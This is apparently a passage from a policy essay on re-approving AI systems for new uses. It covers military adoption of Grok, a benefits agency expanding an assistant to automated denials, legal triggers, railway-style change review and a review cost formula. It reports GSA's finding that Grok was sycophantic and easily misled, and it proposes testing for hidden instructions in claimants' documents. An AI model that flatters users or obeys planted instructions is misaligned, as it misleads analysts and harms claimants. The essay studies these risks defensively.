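- In January 2026, while regulators were investigating Grok's images, Hegseth said that Grok would soon be running inside the department's networks.
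- In February 2026, Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, the term that Anthropic was refusing.

None of the three official announcements included test results for the new settings. The December announcement promised users "real-time global insights" from X, which could help an analyst follow a fast-moving crisis. But by xAI's account, material from X had shaped Grok's worst answers in July, so the feature was an obvious one to test. An adversary could also flood X with false posts about a battle to see whether Grok passed them on to military staff.

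In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that GSA had tested Grok 4 and found that it fell short of the safety standard for general federal use. Officials described the model as sycophantic (too ready to agree with its users) and too easily misled by faulty or biased data. GSA did not publish the evaluation at the time, so outsiders could not judge its methods or tell whether it covered the version that the military was going to use.

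These findings matter more for a redeployment than the July posts do. An agency can remove a bad instruction, but a tendency to agree with users is likely to persist when the model moves to another office. In a targeting unit, a sycophantic model might reinforce an analyst's mistaken theory instead of pointing out the evidence against it. Grok may have improved since then, and xAI has released newer models, so the unit would need to test the one it planned to use.

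### What Congress asked

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in September 2025 to question how xAI had won its agreement with the department, citing Grok's offensive posts and misinformation and Musk's recent role in the government. In March 2026 she wrote again about classified networks, asking what xAI had told the department about Grok's security and safety controls and whether officials had checked that information.

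Warren's March question is close to the one a re-approval should answer, since some of xAI's safeguards might not work on the department's own network. It is relevant even though Warren is a political opponent of both Musk and the administration. The department could have answered it without revealing secrets, for example by naming the office that tested Grok, the version it tested and the uses it approved.

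Officials did not need to show that Grok was free of faults. The department had good reasons to want several suppliers, especially after it lost confidence in one. Staff who compare answers from two models may also catch errors they would miss with one, though this depends on knowing where each model is weak.

### Suppliers that accept every lawful use

The government gave xAI access to more networks despite Grok's public failures. Anthropic lost its place after two years in which government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage limits. In the public record, the deciding factor is the contract term allowing all lawful uses, which xAI accepted and Anthropic did not.

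A government may choose suppliers on that basis, and both courts accepted that the Defense Department does not have to buy from Anthropic. But Anthropic told its customer that a product was not ready for a particular use, and soon afterward faced exclusion from all defense work. Another supplier with similar doubts about its own model now has a reason to keep them to itself, or to mention them only in a long technical document. The department will have to rely more on its own testers to find those weaknesses, including when a unit uses an approved model for a new task.

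## Designing a re-approval test

An agency that has to find a model's weaknesses for itself needs a test it can repeat whenever staff give the model new work. Suppose the federal benefits agency from the earlier examples has approved an assistant for office work and now expands its use in three stages. At stage 1, the assistant summarizes claim files for caseworkers. At stage 2, it also recommends which claims to deny. At stage 3, it denies claims and sends the letters itself. A social security agency in an EU country buys the same product and goes through the same stages, and the model stays the same throughout at both agencies.

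### One assistant under US and EU rules

| Instrument | Triggering event | Who decides whether it applies | What someone must redo | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | A more capable model or a severe risk | Developer | Analysis of catastrophic risks | None |
| OpenAI's and Google's usage policies | A high-stakes decision without human review | Agency first, then developer | No tests, but the agency must restore human review | 3 |
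| GSA's AI clause (US only) | The vendor replaces or weakens the product | Vendor | No tests, but the vendor must give notice | None |
| FedRAMP's notice rules (US only) | A significant change to the cloud service | Cloud provider | Provider's impact analysis | 3, if the provider has to add a tool |
| Security authorization (US only) | New data or access that changes the security risk | Agency's authorizing official | Affected security checks | 1 and 3 |
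| OMB's M-25-21 (US only) | The output becomes a principal basis for decisions on benefits | Agency, whose chief AI officer can overrule staff | Testing, impact assessment and signed risk acceptance | 2, with reassessment at 3 |
| GDPR (EU only) | A new or changed high risk to people whose data the agency uses | Agency | Data protection impact assessment | Probably 1, with reviews at 2 and 3 |
| AI Act conformity assessment (EU only, from December 2027) | The purpose becomes high-risk, or someone substantially modifies the system | Whoever becomes the provider, possibly the agency | Conformity assessment | 2, and perhaps 3 |
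| AI Act fundamental rights assessment (EU only, from December 2027) | First high-risk use, or a change in what the assessment describes | Agency | Fundamental rights impact assessment | 2, with an update at 3 |

At stage 1, both agencies have to consider who can see the files. None of these rules clearly requires either agency to measure whether the summaries are accurate, unless caseworkers start deciding claims from the summaries alone. OMB's M-25-21 lists AI "inappropriately repurposed in a context for which it was not intended" as a source of risk, and it counts risks from AI that only informs a decision. But its mandatory practices would not usually apply at this stage.

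According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory work might cover the summaries, but not if they are part of a complex configuration that materially influences high-risk decisions. A summary that lists the documents in a file would probably be exempt, but one that adds "income appears inconsistent with bank statements" evaluates the claimant and is close to a recommendation.

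Stage 2 triggers the most work because US and EU rules both single out decisions about eligibility for benefits. Having a caseworker sign each denial would probably not exempt the system from those rules. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a hiring system as potentially high-risk if it heavily influences which candidates advance, even when a recruiter formally decides, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The same reasoning should apply to benefits.

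Stage 3 could do the most harm, but it is less certain to trigger re-approval. Under M-25-21, each agency writes its own rules for reassessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) puts evaluating eligibility and denying benefits under the same heading. The move from stage 2 to stage 3 may therefore stay within a single listed use, a case CERRE treats as a gray area. The GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects, so the EU agency would normally need a law authorizing stage 3.

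Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm the last stage can do, even with very simple software. The country's welfare agency had long compared benefit records with tax data, and staff had checked the mismatches. Under Robodebt, a computer spread people's annual income evenly over the year and issued debt notices with little human checking. In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

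### The test in order

The agency should start by recording the old scope precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether a new use falls within it, such as "drafting and summarizing internal documents, by headquarters staff, without access to claim files" rather than "office support."

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025), a voluntary international standard, offers a usable template with separate entries for intended uses, unintended uses, the deployment environment and the people affected. The agency could write under unintended uses that it has not tested the assistant on claims. A manager who later wants to use it on claims would find the warning in the file.

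Next, the agency lists every difference between the old use and the new one. The standard's final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, advises organizations to consider reassessment when any of these change:

- the intended use or the users;
- what customers expect;
- the system, including its data and performance;
- the operating environment;
- the surrounding context, such as laws, contracts, affected groups, locations and sectors.

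This list covers all three stages. The draft also advises completing the assessment before making the change. Few of the binding rules require this as plainly.

CERRE proposes that EU guidance sort changes to high-risk systems into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organization. The organizational layer includes changes to human oversight, so stage 3 would count as a change even if switching off the caseworker's review took only one setting.

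The agency then asks which old evidence each difference undermines, and tests only those points.

| Difference | Old evidence now in doubt | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim files replace meeting notes (stage 1) | Accuracy on meeting notes | Compare summaries of closed claims with the files, including photographed pay slips |
| The assistant applies eligibility rules (stage 2) | Ratings of its writing and summaries | Compare its recommendations with decisions that experienced staff have checked |
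| Caseworkers see a recommendation before they decide (stage 2) | Caseworkers' past error rate | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many caseworkers catch |
| The assistant can send letters (stage 3) | Security tests of a product that could only read | Try to trigger a letter with instructions hidden in a claimant's document |
| Nobody reviews a denial (stage 3) | Results that depended on a caseworker's review | Measure the assistant's errors alone, and time how long a correction takes |

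The agency can keep its evidence on encryption and staff log-ins if those parts of the system stay the same.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the tests for stages 2 and 3 fit together. Suppose 50,000 eligible families apply each year, and caseworkers working without the assistant wrongly deny 0.8% of them, or 400 families. The agency runs the assistant on 400 closed claims from eligible families, and the assistant wrongly recommends denying eight, or 2%. When the agency plants wrong recommendations among real ones, caseworkers catch three-quarters of the planted ones.

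At stage 2, the assistant would wrongly recommend denying benefits to about 1,000 families a year. If caseworkers caught 750 of those errors and added no others, 250 families would wrongly lose benefits, fewer than the present 400. At stage 3, the same assistant with the same error rate would cause all 1,000 to lose them, a much worse result than current practice.

With eight errors in 400 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9%. Even the low end is above 0.8%, so the result is enough to reject stage 3, but it is weaker support for stage 2. Caseworkers who know about a test may check more carefully than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

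The agency should choose its pass marks before it sees the results. Otherwise, managers who have already announced a launch date will be tempted to decide that 2% is good enough. The official who signs can approve all, part, or none of the use. Here, it would be sensible to approve stage 2 for six months on one type of benefit and refuse stage 3.

Finally, the approval should name the events that would reopen it. For stage 2, those could include:

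- a new model, or new instructions for the existing one;
- permission to send letters or change payments;
- use on another benefit;
- a 20% rise in the number of claims per caseworker;
- caseworkers accepting more than 98% of recommendations for a month;
- a rise in the share of appeals that families win;
- the end of the six months.

A high acceptance rate might mean that the assistant has improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking. The agency could find out which by planting errors again. Staff reports of incorrect output should count too.

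### How railways judge a change

These steps help an agency decide what to test, but not how thoroughly to test it. Railway companies in the EU have to make that judgment under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which replaced a similar regulation from 2009. The current regulation covers organizational and operational changes as well as technical ones, so a change in who maintains the signals can count as much as new signals.

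The company that proposes a change first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does, the company uses expert judgment and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant. If the change is not significant, the company only has to record its reasons for that decision. A significant change requires a full risk assessment, and an independent body must examine both the process and the results.

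| Criterion | Stage 1: summaries | Stage 2: recommendations | Stage 3: automatic denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible worst result of a failure | A caseworker misses a document and decides wrongly | Families lose benefits if caseworkers agree with bad advice | Many families lose benefits before anyone looks |
| Novelty | The agency has not used AI on claims | Caseworkers have not worked from AI advice | The agency has never sent unreviewed denials |
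| Complexity | The assistant reads files | It also applies eligibility rules | It also connects to payment and mailing systems |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Staff can compare a summary with the file | The agency can compare advice with final decisions | Errors may appear only when families appeal |
| Difficulty of going back | Staff return to reading whole files | Easy while caseworkers keep their skills | Hard if the agency has cut its caseworkers |
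| Earlier changes judged not significant | None | Stage 1, if the agency called it minor | Any earlier stage the agency called minor |

Two of these criteria address problems that make redeployment hard to regulate. Under the regulation, novelty includes what is new to the organization, even if it is routine elsewhere, so a benefits agency could not skip a review because thousands of offices already use the same assistant. The company must also consider recent changes that it judged not significant, so it cannot avoid a review by dividing a large change into small ones.

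The agency could reasonably treat stage 1 as not significant if it kept a written explanation and caseworkers still opened the files. That is harder to justify for stage 2, and stage 3 does badly on every criterion.

The railway rule has weaknesses as a model. It doesn't weight its criteria, and the company judges its own change, usually with an interest in calling it minor. The rule also deals with accidents and doesn't cover discrimination. A railway's worst case may be a single crash, while an error in a benefits system may do moderate harm to thousands of families, so an agency should add the number of people affected as a seventh criterion.

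The regulation also lets a company compare a changed system with a "reference system", one that has proved acceptably safe in use, and this kind of comparison could help set pass marks. The agency's caseworkers were the reference in the example above. The comparison works only if current practice is acceptable, so an agency that wrongly denies one eligible family in ten should not settle for an assistant that does no worse.

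### When a review is worth its cost

A simple formula can help with the same decision. Let p be the chance that a new use has a serious hidden problem, d the chance that a review would find it, L the loss if nobody finds it in time, and C the cost of the review and the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is C + p × (1 − d) × L, since the review costs C and misses some problems. The review is therefore worth doing when

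p × d × L > C

Suppose a review costs $200,000, including the delay, and has a 60% chance of finding a serious problem. The problem, if it exists, would wrongly cut off 5,000 families who would lose $4,000 each, so L is $20 million. All these numbers are illustrative. The agency should do the review if

p > 200,000 / (0.6 × 20,000,000), or about 1.7%.

Skipping the review makes financial sense only if the agency is more than 98% sure that the new use has no serious hidden problem. Few agencies could be that confident about stage 2 before testing it.

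The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | C | d | L | Review if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of stage 2 | $200,000 | 0.6 | $20 million | 1.7% |
| The same review, but staff only fill in forms | $200,000 | 0.05 | $20 million | 20% |
| Delay also keeps families waiting for aid | $1 million | 0.6 | $20 million | 8.3% |
| Short check of stage 1 | $10,000 | 0.3 | $1 million | 3.3% |
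| The agency counts only its own losses at stage 2 | $200,000 | 0.6 | $1 million | 33% |

The agency can estimate p × d, the chance that a review finds a serious problem, from its own records, without estimating p and d separately. This helps because nobody knows p in advance, and a manager who wants to skip the review can always call it 1%. If 3 of the agency's last 40 reviews of similar changes found a serious problem, p × d is about 7.5%, and the next review would avoid an expected loss of $1.5 million for $200,000. With these costs, reviews pay for themselves if more than one in 100 finds a serious problem. A small agency may have too few past reviews to make this estimate, so agencies would benefit from pooling their results.

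The formula fails when the people deciding do not bear the loss. In the last row of the table, the agency counts the $1 million it would spend on reopening cases but not the families' $20 million, so the threshold rises to 33%. An agency might even save money through wrongful denials, because some families never appeal. L should therefore include everyone's losses, and someone who is not responsible for the agency's budget or backlog should estimate it.

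The formula also treats every harm as a monetary loss. If the assistant denied more claims from people with foreign names, detecting the pattern might cost more than those people lost in benefits, but the agency would still have no right to discriminate against them. A legal duty to assess a system also still applies when p falls below a threshold.

US constitutional law does allow some weighing of this kind. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered what procedure the government owed people before it stopped their disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. These correspond roughly to L, p, d and C. But a court did the weighing, and it was deciding when people should get a hearing, not whether they should get one. An agency could use the formula similarly, by meeting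 its legal duties first and then calculating how much further testing is worthwhile.

### Who should hold the duty

Although developers know how their models fail, the agency should have the duty to start a review, because usually only the agency knows that a new use is about to begin. CERRE points out that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor everything they do, just as Anthropic could not see the Defense Department's prompts.

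Railway law takes this approach. The company proposing a change is responsible for assessing it and must make sure that someone manages the risks its suppliers introduce. It can use contracts to make suppliers take part. A shared record names the organization that must manage each hazard. In a benefits system, the vendor might have to manage the risk of hidden instructions hijacking the model, and the agency the risk that caseworkers stop checking the model's advice.

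When the vendor makes a change, such as replacing the model, it should have to warn the agency in advance and hand over its test results. The agency should still decide whether to keep using the assistant on claims, since the vendor cannot know how the new model handles them.

The two sides need different information from each other. The vendor, with the developer's help, should tell the agency:

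- which version and settings it tested, and which safeguards the results depend on;
- known failures, and error rates for different types of document;
- planned changes to the model, instructions or filters, early enough for the agency to test them.

The agency should tell the vendor:

- what the new use is and whether a person will review the output;
- which tools it will connect and which safeguards it cannot run;
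- what failures it finds, with claimants' personal details removed.

US agencies already have the beginnings of such an exchange for language models. OMB's December 2025 memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs them to get model and system cards, usage policies, user guides and a way for users to send feedback, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The memorandum also requires a process for staff to report answers that violate its unbiased AI principles, and an agency could use the same process for misread pay slips. But the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and most of this information goes from the vendor to the agency.

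The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 deals with assigning responsibilities within one organization, so it does not fill that gap. Agencies and vendors therefore have to divide the work by contract. CERRE wants EU guidance to specify what documents and technical access an original provider must normally give a new one, and how to protect trade secrets. Such a list would help small agencies most, since they have little power to negotiate.

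Within the agency, OMB encourages giving the decision to an official accountable for the program's results. That official has good reason to care whether eligible families get paid, but may also be under pressure to clear a backlog. The independent reviewer's comments should therefore go to the official before the decision, as M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses.

A county with a dozen caseworkers could not run all these tests. Its state could build one set of test claims for all its counties and run the assistant on them. Each county would then check only what differed locally, such as how its caseworkers respond to the advice.

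### Delay, duplicated work and box-ticking

Delay is the most serious objection, because families may be waiting for money while the agency tests a tool that could speed up their claims. The agency can shorten the wait by testing stage 2 during stage 1. The assistant would make recommendations that caseworkers could not see, and the agency would compare them with the caseworkers' decisions. No family would wait longer, and the agency would test on current claims instead of old ones.

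The agency could also let the assistant approve simple claims before letting it deny any. Families would get their money sooner, and a wrong approval would cost the agency money instead of leaving a family without food. This works less well if the agency later demands the money back, so where the law allows, it should decide in advance not to recover payments that result from the assistant's mistakes.

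For smaller changes, the ISO/IEC draft suggests a short version of the assessment to decide whether a full one is needed. If a new team of caseworkers will do the same work with the same files, an hour with a checklist might be enough.

It is fair to complain that the present rules duplicate work, since the EU agency might have to describe the same claimants, data and staff in three assessments. The railway regulation tells companies and assessors to avoid duplication between its independent assessment and other required checks, and ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on aligning different impact assessments. An agency could keep one description of the system and one set of test results, and let each official add only what their decision requires. A privacy official and a benefits director could still reach different conclusions from the shared file.

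Once the agency has checked the right answers, it can also reuse the 400 test claims on each new model, as long as the vendor has not seen them and the eligibility rules have not changed. The first review is therefore likely to be the most expensive.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), an inspector general found that the Small Business Administration needed an AI governance board and better classifications for high-impact uses. OMB had told large agencies to convene such boards by July 2025. Requiring an agency to classify each use therefore does not ensure that it classifies them well, and a misclassified use can miss every later check.

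Clearer wording would help a little, because a manager is more likely to recognize "the assistant starts recommending denials" than "a modification of the intended purpose". CERRE wants EU guidance that engineers and product teams can use, as well as lawyers.

The form-filling row in the table of thresholds shows why review quality matters. A review with only a 5% chance of finding a serious problem is seldom worth $200,000, and it may do harm by making staff trust the assistant more. Agencies should record how many reviews found a problem and how many changed a decision. An inspector general could also put a known fault, such as an out-of-date income limit, into a copy of the assistant and see whether the review finds it. Repeating this with different faults would give the agency a rough estimate of d.
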